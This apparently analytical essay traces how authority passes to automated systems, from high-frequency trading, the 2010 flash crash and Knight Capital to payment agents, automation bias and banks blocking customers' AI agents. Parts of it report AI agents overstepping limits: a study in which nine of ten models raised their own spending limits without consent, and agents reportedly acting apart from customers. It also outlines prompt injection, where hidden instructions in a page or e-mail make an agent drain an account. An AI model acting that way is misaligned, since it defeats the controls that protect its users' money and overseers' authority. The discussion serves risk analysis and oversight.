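Budish and colleagues studied two products that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract in Chicago known as the E-mini, and the other is a fund whose shares trade in New York. When the price of one moves, the other has to follow, and a quick firm can profit from the gap. Using exchange data accurate to the millisecond, they found that the median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. The median profit per gap stayed about the same.

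Trading firms paid heavily to save milliseconds. Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and the New York area that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. A firm that used the cable had an advantage only until its rivals used it too, much as North gained from delegating only while South did not delegate.

This pair of products was worth about $75 million a year to the winners. Nobody knew what the whole race was worth, because ordinary market data leave out the orders that fail. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained these orders for *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. At the FCA's request, the London Stock Exchange provided every message to and from its traders in the 350 largest UK shares over 43 trading days in 2015. The roughly 2.2 billion messages included the replies sent to firms whose orders were too late. The researchers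 could therefore identify races, in which several participants tried to trade the same share at the same price at almost the same instant and some failed.

Each of the 100 largest shares had 537 races a day on average, roughly one a minute, and the races made up about 22% of trading volume. The winner typically beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winning message had arrived after the runner-up's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it ahead. Six firms won 82% of the races.

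The average race was worth only about £2. Over a year this adds up to around £60 million in the UK and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how long a race may last, and it is based on nine weeks of trading at one exchange. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) compares the London results with similar losses in cryptocurrency trading.

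The race costs investors about half a basis point (0.005%), or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending it would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. They think ordinary savers need not worry, although large investors should. Because the cost is small and widely shared, few people have a reason to demand change, so such a race can continue for years.

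### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A more visible danger is that automated systems will react to each other faster than people can step in. The staffs of two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the best-known case, the 2010 flash crash, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The times and figures here come from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

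Worries about Greek debt had already pushed prices down that day, and offers to buy the E-mini had fallen by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale by the same group, which combined manual orders with algorithms that took account of price, had needed more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts.

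High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very often and hold positions briefly, bought some of the contracts and soon began to sell them. With few other buyers, they traded the same contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. With a target of 9% of trading volume, the algorithm would sell another 9,000 contracts for every extra 100,000 traded this way, even if no new investor had bought any.

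The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes and another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago exchange's safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. But many firms that made markets in individual shares had built similar pauses into their own systems. These took effect at about the same time, and many firms then withdrew. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

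Each firm had a good reason to pause its own system, but together the pauses removed the buyers that the market needed. No single firm had to consider this harm to others.

The fund's share of the blame is still in dispute. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". The regulators' numbers support him to some extent. In the 13 minutes before the pause, the fund's algorithm sold about 35,000 of the 80,000 or more contracts that investors of its kind sold. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's orders never forced a trade at the going price, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of them did. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports both claims. In 2015 American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, over large E-mini orders he never meant to fill, and he pleaded guilty the next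 year.

The role of high-frequency traders is just as disputed. Using records of every E-mini account, Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms traded during the crash much as they had on the three days before. High-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. A 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. If the traders' behaviour did not change, tests of their systems on an ordinary day might well have found nothing wrong.

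Some of the new controls arrived within weeks, but others took years. Market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large enough fall, were introduced after the 1987 crash, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. On 20 May, the SEC's chair told Congress that the exchanges had proposed halts for single shares. The SEC approved these for S&P 500 companies on 10 June. They stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Lower thresholds for the market-wide halts, and price bands to prevent trades in single shares at extreme prices, took until April 2013.

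### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to software that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signalled to this software when an order was complete, and did not retest it.

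In July 2012 Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. A technician missed one of eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, which was still on the missed server. When the market opened, that server ran the old code and kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

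Knight lost about $10 million for each of those minutes, and people were watching throughout. Several things kept them from stopping it sooner:

- Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened. Nobody had designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- Senior staff saw an unusual position build up at the opening, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from.
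- The account had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen showed no limits, gave no automatic warnings and ran late when trading was heavy.
- Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Engineers looked for the fault while the orders kept going out, then removed the new software from the seven servers that worked. Those servers began running the old code too.

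A limit that automatically blocked orders would have stopped most of this even if no one understood the fault, and the law already required one. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010 and mostly in effect from July 2011, makes brokers check orders against set limits before sending them. Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls and decided they met the rule, but didn't consider what would happen if the order system itself failed.

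After the loss, the SEC brought its first case under the rule and fined Knight $12 million in October 2013. In November 2014 it adopted stricter standards for the computer systems of exchanges and clearing houses, but not for those of brokers like Knight.

The Knight case gives the competitive argument only limited support. A broker that missed the exchange's start date might have lost business, and Knight had only four weeks between the programme's approval and its launch. But the SEC blames poor procedures and doesn't mention haste. Other traders also got worse prices that morning, but Knight itself bore a huge loss, so it already had a strong reason to install a limit. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and it fixed only that fault. Making firms pay for their agents' mistakes may not help much if managers don't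 see the danger.

### What investors gained

Electronic trading also made investing much cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues, who measured the waste, say the move from people to computers clearly improved trading costs overall. Some of the best evidence comes from 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes a few stocks at a time. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used the staggered start to separate the effect of automation from other changes, and found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies.

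Most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to research that Aquilina and colleagues cite. Computers were not the only cause, since American exchanges also began quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar in 2001. But most of the savings came before most of the increase in speed, which cut the time that price gaps between Chicago and New York lasted from 97 milliseconds to 7.

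Delegation can begin as useful innovation and later become a wasteful race in the same market. A regulatory ban on electronic trading in 1995 would have cost investors far more than half a basis point.

### Why exchanges have not ended the race

Budish and colleagues proposed keeping the computers and changing how exchanges process orders. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at a single price that balances supply and demand. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its £10.01 offer. If it didn't, the nine buyers would have to compete on price, which would push it towards £10.05.

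A firm that is one millisecond faster than the others gains from its speed only if news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, that happens about 1% of the time, so extra speed is worth much less. But the interval is hard to choose. If it is too short, speed matters again, and if it is too long, investors wait longer and face more risk that the price will move.

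Major exchanges have not adopted the design, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), but some exchanges have tried similar approaches. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, and that the American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second.

An exchange has little reason to switch alone. In a talk on the website of the investment firm a16z crypto, Budish explains that exchanges earn their money from selling data and speed rather than from trading fees. Switching would make an exchange's own fast connections less valuable, and the exchange would have to persuade traders to leave markets where they can already find buyers and sellers. If it succeeded, its rivals could copy the design and win the traders back. A rule for all exchanges would remove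 this problem, but the exchanges and fast trading firms that profit from the race have good reason to oppose one.

### How far the precedent reaches

Trading algorithms follow fixed rules in narrow markets, while AI agents work out their own steps across many tasks. In 2010, an agent told to "reduce our exposure to shares" might have noticed that buyers had vanished and stopped selling, which the mutual fund's algorithm could not do. The agent might also have borrowed money or sold something else.

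The controls on trading depend on that narrowness too. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) describes how algorithms in most electronic markets work from the same visible information, such as current offers, past trades and the market's rules. An exchange can halt trading in a share when its price moves 10%, and it can cancel trades afterwards. A company's agent may pay suppliers, draw on a credit line and negotiate with other agents in one afternoon. No single price shows that something has gone wrong, so a circuit breaker for agents would need a different trigger, and it might not be possible to cancel the payments afterwards.

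Speed is also rewarded differently in lending. In latency arbitrage, a firm that is faster by a millionth of a second takes the whole profit. A small business gains a lot when a loan decision takes minutes instead of weeks, but very little when it takes four minutes instead of five. Once decisions take minutes, banks would have much less reason to keep getting faster, unless borrowers began to take whichever offer arrived first.

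## How an agent's permissions widen in small steps

Trading firms automated while openly competing to be faster. In most other firms, an AI agent is more likely to gain authority through a series of small changes that different people approve for different reasons. Competition can make these changes happen sooner, but several would happen even in a firm with no rivals.

### From drafting payments to sending them

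A hypothetical payment company pays suppliers' invoices for small businesses, 3,000 of them a day. In January it installs an AI agent, and over the next year and a half the work passes through five stages:

1. The agent drafts each payment, and a clerk checks the invoice and sends the money.
2. The agent prepares the whole payment, and the clerk presses a button to approve it.
3. The agent sends ordinary payments of up to £1,000 by itself. The clerk sees only the exceptions, such as larger sums, new suppliers and invoices that match no order.
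4. The agent settles most exceptions too. The clerk checks a sample of one payment in twenty, after the money has gone.
5. The limit rises to £5,000, then £25,000, then £100,000.

Every change had a good reason. The clerk had been retyping what the agent had drafted. By spring she had approved thousands of small payments and refused none. Exceptions piled up on Fridays and nearly always proved harmless. The £1,000 limit delayed payments that customers wanted to make the same day. The operations manager agreed to one change, the finance director agreed to another, and the head of customer service asked for a third.

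The agent has gone from decision support to conditional autonomy, but nobody decided that it should send £100,000 without human review. The board would probably have said no if asked in January to allow this.

In finance, this sequence is still mostly an expectation. The AI Consortium is a group of firms and academics that discusses AI with the UK's financial regulators. At its February 2026 meeting, members suggested that firms now tend to choose lower-risk, lower-return uses and may over time move to riskier uses that could earn more, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Some suppliers already recommend the third stage. Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports.

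### What 3,000 clean payments prove

On its first day of sending payments alone, the agent makes 3,000 payments with no failures. This is only limited evidence that it is reliable, because an agent that fails on average once in every 2,000 payments would still have no failures in 3,000 payments more than one time in five.

The usual way to read such a record is to ask how bad the agent could be and still have a reasonable chance of producing it. If each payment fails with probability p, the chance of n clean payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

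(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 payments the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true failure rate may be much lower, but the record can't rule out 0.1%, which would mean three failures a day at 3,000 payments a day. With a limit of £1,000 per payment, those three failures could lose up to £3,000 a day. With a limit of £100,000, the same agent with the same record could lose up to £300,000 a day.

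To get the bound back down to £3,000 a day at the higher limit, the company would need 300,000 clean payments, which takes 100 days. Limits can easily grow faster than records, because a record grows by the same number of payments each month while managers often raise limits by multiples. If the company doubles the £1,000 limit every month and the agent never fails, the bound on daily losses is about £200 after one month, £1,070 after six and £34,000 after twelve.

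Even this calculation overstates how reliable the agent is, because it treats small payments as evidence about large ones. Fraudsters have much more reason to study an agent that can send £100,000 than one that can send £1,000. Quiet months also don't show what the agent would do in market stress, when a bank is in trouble and many suppliers want their money early.

The formula also assumes that payments fail independently. Knight Capital's software worked until the morning it sent millions of wrong orders, and a long clean record would have given no warning of that. The record may also come from an earlier version of the agent. Members of the AI Consortium discussed how little control firms may have over changes that suppliers make to their models, often at short notice. Wrong payments that nobody noticed are also counted as clean.

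### Forty-two reviewers

People could look for such errors by checking every payment. A reviewer who takes two minutes per case can check 240 cases in eight hours without breaks, so the company would need 13 reviewers for its 3,000 daily payments. If fast service attracts customers and the agent's work grows to 10,000 actions a day, the company would need 42 reviewers.

It could also keep the 13 and give them 37 seconds per case. It could then still truthfully say that a person approves every payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the condition in which agents act faster than people can review, and warns that it can exist unnoticed long before anything fails.

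Checking a sample of payments is much cheaper than checking them all. Three people can review one in twenty of 10,000 daily payments, which comes to 500 cases a day. But if ten of the 10,000 are fraudulent, the sample has only a 40% chance of including any of them, and the money has already gone by the time someone reviews it.

Some checks cost more than they save. If a reviewer costs £160 a day, each check costs 67p. Assume that one payment in a thousand fails and that the reviewer spots 40% of the failures. A check then saves 0.04% of the payment on average, so it pays for itself only on payments above roughly £1,700. A company that stops checking smaller payments has made a sensible decision if both assumptions are right, but the 40% figure is doubtful.

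### How often reviewers notice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. In the payment company's second stage, approving takes one click, while refusing probably means phoning the supplier.

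Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a task closer to approving a payment. It hired 1,053 paid testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, which asked for permission before it acted. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

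Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing human approval with that automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, which may matter a great deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and none in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. A clerk who would have to explain a missing £100,000 might do much better than 13.6%, but these experiments can't show how much better.

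Reviewers miss faults through carelessness, but they can also miss them when they look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew the programming language Python each supervised a coding agent through six tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a hidden fault that the supplied tests did not catch, and the instructions had warned that those tests covered only the basics. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five, so a manager will learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

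Timing may matter too. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small, and over the whole experiment people did no better after seeing a failure than before, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, one correct result is enough to make a reviewer less careful, and nearly all the results that a payment approver sees are correct.

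Missed errors also make the agent's record misleading. If reviewers overlook six in ten hidden errors and nobody finds them later, the agent looks much safer than it is, and raising its limit again seems more justified.

### How users of a coding agent gave up approving

The best evidence on how approval changes with experience is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In the period it covers, late 2025 to early 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve every action, but they could switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. The gradual rise fits a slow build-up of trust better than a single decision.

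Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. It concedes that they may have set harder tasks, which need more correction. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on automation from the start, in which case the rise partly reflects who kept using the agent.

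The longest stretches of unsupervised work also grew. At the start of October 2025, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January that threshold had passed 45 minutes. It rose smoothly even when new models came out, so better models probably don't fully explain the increase. The threshold fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow more than they appear to. Permission to run any Python program, for example, lets the agent do almost anything. A payment company would make the same mistake if it let its agent pay only approved suppliers but also let the agent add suppliers to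 the list.

Anthropic, the supplier, took the next step on 14 August 2026, when it made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans. Users who had already chosen a setting could keep it. Large corporate customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. So an agent's permissions can widen without any manager at the customer's firm proposing it.

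This evidence comes mostly from software work. Nearly half of the actions agents took for Anthropic's business customers were in software engineering, and finance accounted for a few per cent at most. A programmer can test code by running it, and can usually withdraw it before release. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in finance may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust. Interrupting an agent is also less useful when a payment arrives within seconds. The rise from 20% to 40% therefore shows that people relax approval with experience, but we can't infer from it how fast or how far banks will do so.

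### Work reorganised around the agent

Once an agent works well, people make other plans that depend on it. Nuro, a company that uses Claude Code, has agents run research overnight and hand over finished work by morning. Nobody is there to approve each step, so if Nuro went back to requiring approval, it would have to give up the overnight research. The payment company might promise customers same-day payment, move ten of its clerks into sales, and stop teaching new clerks to check invoices by hand.

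The last of these changes weakens whatever review is left. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automated systems wears down the skills people need to supervise them. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face a constant stream of requests stop paying attention to what they approve. This is a position paper, and much of the research behind it concerns older kinds of automation. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that skill matters, though its groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, and the six beginners fixed 17%. People who often handed long tasks to AI agents were no better at finding faults than people who rarely did, so practice in using agents doesn't seem to replace knowledge of the work.

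An agent's work can also become more important while every limit stays the same. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% over the period, based on what freelancers charge for similar jobs. At the payment company, staff might first give the agent stationery invoices and later tax payments, all below £1,000. A missed tax payment can cost a customer much more than the amount due.

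### What a rival's speed adds

Even a firm with no competitors would want to save on reviewers, and its clerks would still get tired. Competition also makes delay expensive. Once a rival starts to pay invoices within minutes, the payment company loses one customer, worth £50 in profit, for every 50 payments it holds for review. That adds £1 to the 67p in wages that each check already costs, so a check now pays for itself only on payments above about £4,200, up from £1,700.

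The company can therefore stop checking payments between £1,700 and £4,200 even though its agent is no safer. Its managers could decide this without being reckless or mistaken, because the risk is the same but checking costs more. If customers also had to bear half of any loss, the company would count only its own half, and the threshold would double to about £8,300.

It is hard to say how much output real firms lose by requiring approval. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, users of Claude Code's automated check completed about 25% more code changes than others. This gives a rough idea of the loss, but the teams that switched may have been more productive anyway. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt pressure to keep up, saying, "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind". One suggestion in the AI Consortium was that financial firms are spending quickly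 because they believe the first to adopt AI will gain an advantage. Others doubted this and thought that good data would matter more than speed. Members also noted that pressure to adopt quickly may make it hard for smaller firms to build their controls and skills in time.

Supervisors have begun to accept that people will not keep approving every action an agent takes. In June, Breeden (2026) doubted in *Agents of change* that firms could realistically rely on a human in the loop for everything done by agents that trade and make payments. She added that firms may need more sophisticated governance and accountability, because AI is becoming more capable and the existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents. She did not say that competition would force firms to drop approval. She also said that current use is much more cautious, with people still completing most purchases that agents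 recommend and trading firms using autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research.

The word "all" matters in her statement. A rule that a person must approve every payment above £50,000 could be realistic, because there may be only twenty a day. Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) treated the speech as a possible move towards stricter regulation, after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. Still, the speech may make it harder for a compliance officer to argue for keeping every approval, since colleagues can now reply that even the Bank considers this unrealistic.

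### When small steps are good testing

An engineer might object that widening permissions in small steps is ordinary good practice. A firm should give a new system a small limit and raise it as evidence supports doing so. The automated check that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands also shows that replacing human approval with a better check can make an agent safer.

The objection is correct that small steps are a sound method, since they limit the losses from early failures. But they test an agent only if a bad result can lower its limit. If a clean month leads to a higher limit and a bad month leads only to a discussion, the limit can only rise. Raising limits in steps has to meet three conditions to count as testing.

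The first is that limits depend on evidence the firm defines in advance. Before the agent starts, someone writes down how many clean payments, of what size, will justify each limit, and what kind of failure will lower it. When the supplier changes the model, the count starts again. Evidence about one kind of action should not count towards another. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, proposes a scheme in which an agent may act alone only when its mistakes are minor or easy to reverse and the firm can check its work independently. A person would still have to approve serious or irreversible actions, however good the checks. Nobody has yet tried the scheme on real limits, but it would have stopped the payment company's agent well short of £100,000.

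The second condition is that the firm tests the agent under stress, to learn how it behaves before a crisis comes. The firm can give the agent forged invoices, a sudden change in fifty suppliers' bank details or a day on which half the usual data is missing. According to the Bank of England's minutes of the AI Consortium's June meeting, members observed that many firms rely on a human in the loop, although this may not be practical everywhere, and suggested war games and tests with unexpected inputs as an alternative. The firm can also plant errors to test its human reviewers. If it hides ten false invoices among the day's work and the reviewers catch four, the human check works 40% of the time.

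A firm needs one named person to be responsible for the total amount its agents can send. Suppose twelve teams each have an agent that can send 20 payments an hour, and each team has a good case for raising its limit from £10,000 to £25,000 per payment. Together, these increases raise the amount that can leave the firm in an hour from £2.4 million to £6 million, though none of the team leaders decided on that total. The person responsible would need to know the total, compare it with what the firm could afford to lose, and have the power to refuse an increase even when the request is reasonable on its own.

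Competition makes these conditions harder to keep, because evidence takes time to collect. At 3,000 payments a day, the payment company needs 100 clean days before it can raise the limit to £100,000 with the same bound on daily losses that a £1,000 limit had after one clean day. A rival that accepts ten clean days as enough can offer the higher limit three months earlier.

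## Customers' agents, payments and faster bank runs

A firm decides whether its own agents can send payments, but customers can also give agents authority over money. Someone who gives an AI assistant her bank password has done so, whether or not the bank agrees. Technology and payment companies compete to supply these assistants and carry their transactions, while some of the largest American banks are trying to keep the assistants out.

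### One purchase, from mandate to settlement

A hypothetical customer, Ana, asks her agent on Monday to buy running shoes in size 39 for at most £90, to arrive by Friday. In a well-designed scheme, the purchase goes through five steps:

1. The agent writes a mandate, a record of what it may buy, at what price and by when. Ana approves it with her fingerprint, and her phone adds a digital signature that would reveal any later change.
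2. The agent compares shops and picks a pair at £84.
3. The shop checks that this is the agent Ana appointed and not a fraudster's program. This is authentication.
4. Ana's bank checks the payment against her balance, its fraud rules and any permission limit, then approves or refuses it. This is authorisation.
5. The bank pays the shop's bank, usually a day or two later for a card payment. This is settlement.

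Ana can ask to see the basket before the agent pays, or she can sign the mandate and let the agent pay without her review. If she doesn't review the purchase, the signed record is the main evidence of what she wanted. It can prove that £84 was within her limit, but not that the shoes were a good choice or that the agent didn't favour a shop that pays the agent's supplier a commission.

If Ana gives the agent her password instead, her bank sees no mandate, and the £90 limit exists only in her conversation with the agent. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, an agent that logs in this way has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did.

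A limit is much harder for an agent to change if the bank enforces it on its own computers. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models with digital wallets from Circle, which issues digital money. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten* reports that nine of the ten could raise their own spending limits without anyone's consent.

### Who controls the mandate

Several schemes compete to handle these steps. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, is a common format for signed mandates that works with different payment methods. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe launched the same month, lets customers buy through a chat assistant. Visa and Mastercard announced their own programmes in April 2025, and both replace the card number with a stand-in that only a particular agent can use. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange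 Coinbase introduced x402, which lets software pay for online services in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar.

The sponsors keep revising the details, so the table gives only the basic designs. The last column is an inference from how each company earns money.

| Scheme | Who controls the mandate | Who sets and enforces limits | What the sponsor gains if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
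| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | The customer signs it, and shops and payment firms can check it | The customer sets them, and payment firms check them | Its assistants can shop anywhere, whatever the payment method |
| OpenAI and Stripe | The chat service records the customer's confirmation | The customer confirms the purchase, and Stripe's token caps the amount, seller and time | OpenAI can charge sellers for purchases that begin in its service, and Stripe earns processing fees |
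| Visa and Mastercard | The card network ties the customer's instructions to a registered agent | The customer and her bank set them, and the network and bank enforce them | Agents keep paying by card, and the networks keep their fees |
| x402 | The protocol needs no signed mandate, so whoever controls the wallet decides | The wallet's owner sets them, and the wallet's software enforces them | Coinbase earns more from stablecoins, wallets and its own payment network |

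More than one of these schemes can succeed, since Google's mandates can accompany a card payment or a stablecoin payment. But each sponsor still earns more when more purchases go through, and each request for approval gives the customer a chance to change her mind. Suppose a scheme earns 20p per sale, customers start a million purchases a day, and one in ten gives up when asked to approve the basket. Asking for approval costs the sponsor £20,000 a day. A sponsor that stops asking keeps the extra fees, while customers, shops and banks bear much of the cost of any extra fraud.

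Six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for agents' purchases in September 2026 because they fear something similar. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports their warning that some providers might favour payment methods with weaker safeguards. Banks earn money from the cards that such methods would replace, so the warning is partly a defence of their own business.

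Safety can also attract customers. PYMNTS found that half of Americans say they have used AI to help with a retail purchase, but only 24% of consumers would let an agent both shop and pay. A scheme might gain more by persuading some of the other 76% that their money is safe than by saving them a tap on the screen.

Agents have gone furthest with digital currencies, where they don't need a bank's approval. They have triggered over 138 million transactions through x402, according to figures from the data company Chainalysis, as reported by BTC-ECHO. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that such experiments start with digital currencies because software can already control a wallet there, whereas in traditional finance it would first have to get through account opening, identity checks and decisions about who is liable. But most of the x402 payments were tiny sums for computing power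 or access to AI models. If the average were ten cents, a figure used here only for illustration, all 138 million would total less than $14 million.

### The banks close their doors

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can manage spending. Within weeks, several large American banks restricted what such agents may do in customers' accounts.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents in. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* quotes him as saying, "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them." Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions on its platforms, and the broker Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money. According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, Bank of America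 is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who should pay for their mistakes, and it wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account.

By contrast, Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November allow customers to use agents at their own risk and treat whatever the agent does as the customer's own decision.

None of these firms has banned AI altogether. National Law Review notes that the four it examined (JPMorgan, Schwab, Citigroup and Wells Fargo) still let customers share account data with approved services that can read balances but not move money. An agent with read-only access can tell Ana that her savings would earn more elsewhere, but she has to make the transfer herself.

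On 16 November Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech in Milan that large banks had found agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts when the banks could not confirm that the agents were genuine or that the customers had consented. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that he did not name the banks or say how many incidents there had been, and that he was speaking for himself.

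A customer may have wanted an action that the bank can't verify. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* says that some customers had handed over their passwords, and that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* cites people familiar with the matter, who told the news site Axios about more worrying cases where agents phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, although it has begun to block outside agents.

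In the only count available, Schwab blocks just 10 to 20 attempts by agents to move money each week, though it has tens of millions of accounts. The banks are mostly acting on what agents might do.

### Prudence or protection?

Banks have good reasons to be careful. In a prompt injection attack, a fraudster hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the agent follows them. According to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, warns that such an attack could empty an account and that agents' resistance is "not nearly good enough". A customer can often dispute a card payment, but "there's really no undo button on a wire transfer", says Danny Lohrfink, co-founder of the software company Wealth.com, in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking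 AI Access*.

Banks also have a lot of money to lose. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, while alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%. On $5,000, a customer earns $5 a year at 0.1% and $200 at 4%. Many people don't think the difference is worth an afternoon of paperwork, but an agent could switch accounts for them.

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of these deposits would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings, according to a calculation by an economist at the investment firm Apollo, reported by The Paypers. That is an upper bound, because companies keep some of this money for wages and bills and would not move it for a better rate. If the banks had to pay 3% on only a quarter of the deposits, it would cost them about $12 billion a year, still a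 strong reason for them to keep customers' agents out.

Either a wish to keep cheap deposits or concern about irreversible transfers could explain how the banks have behaved so far. Bank of America, for example, helped write principles for agents that shop but restricts agents that could move deposits.

The banks' next offerings will show more clearly whether security is their main concern. If it is, they should build a safe channel that gives an outside agent its own identity and limits, and let the agent move savings to a competitor once the customer approves. A bank is protecting its deposits if its own agent can move money into a savings account at the same bank without approval, but a transfer to a competitor needs three confirmations. JPMorgan has given no date for direct access by outside agents.

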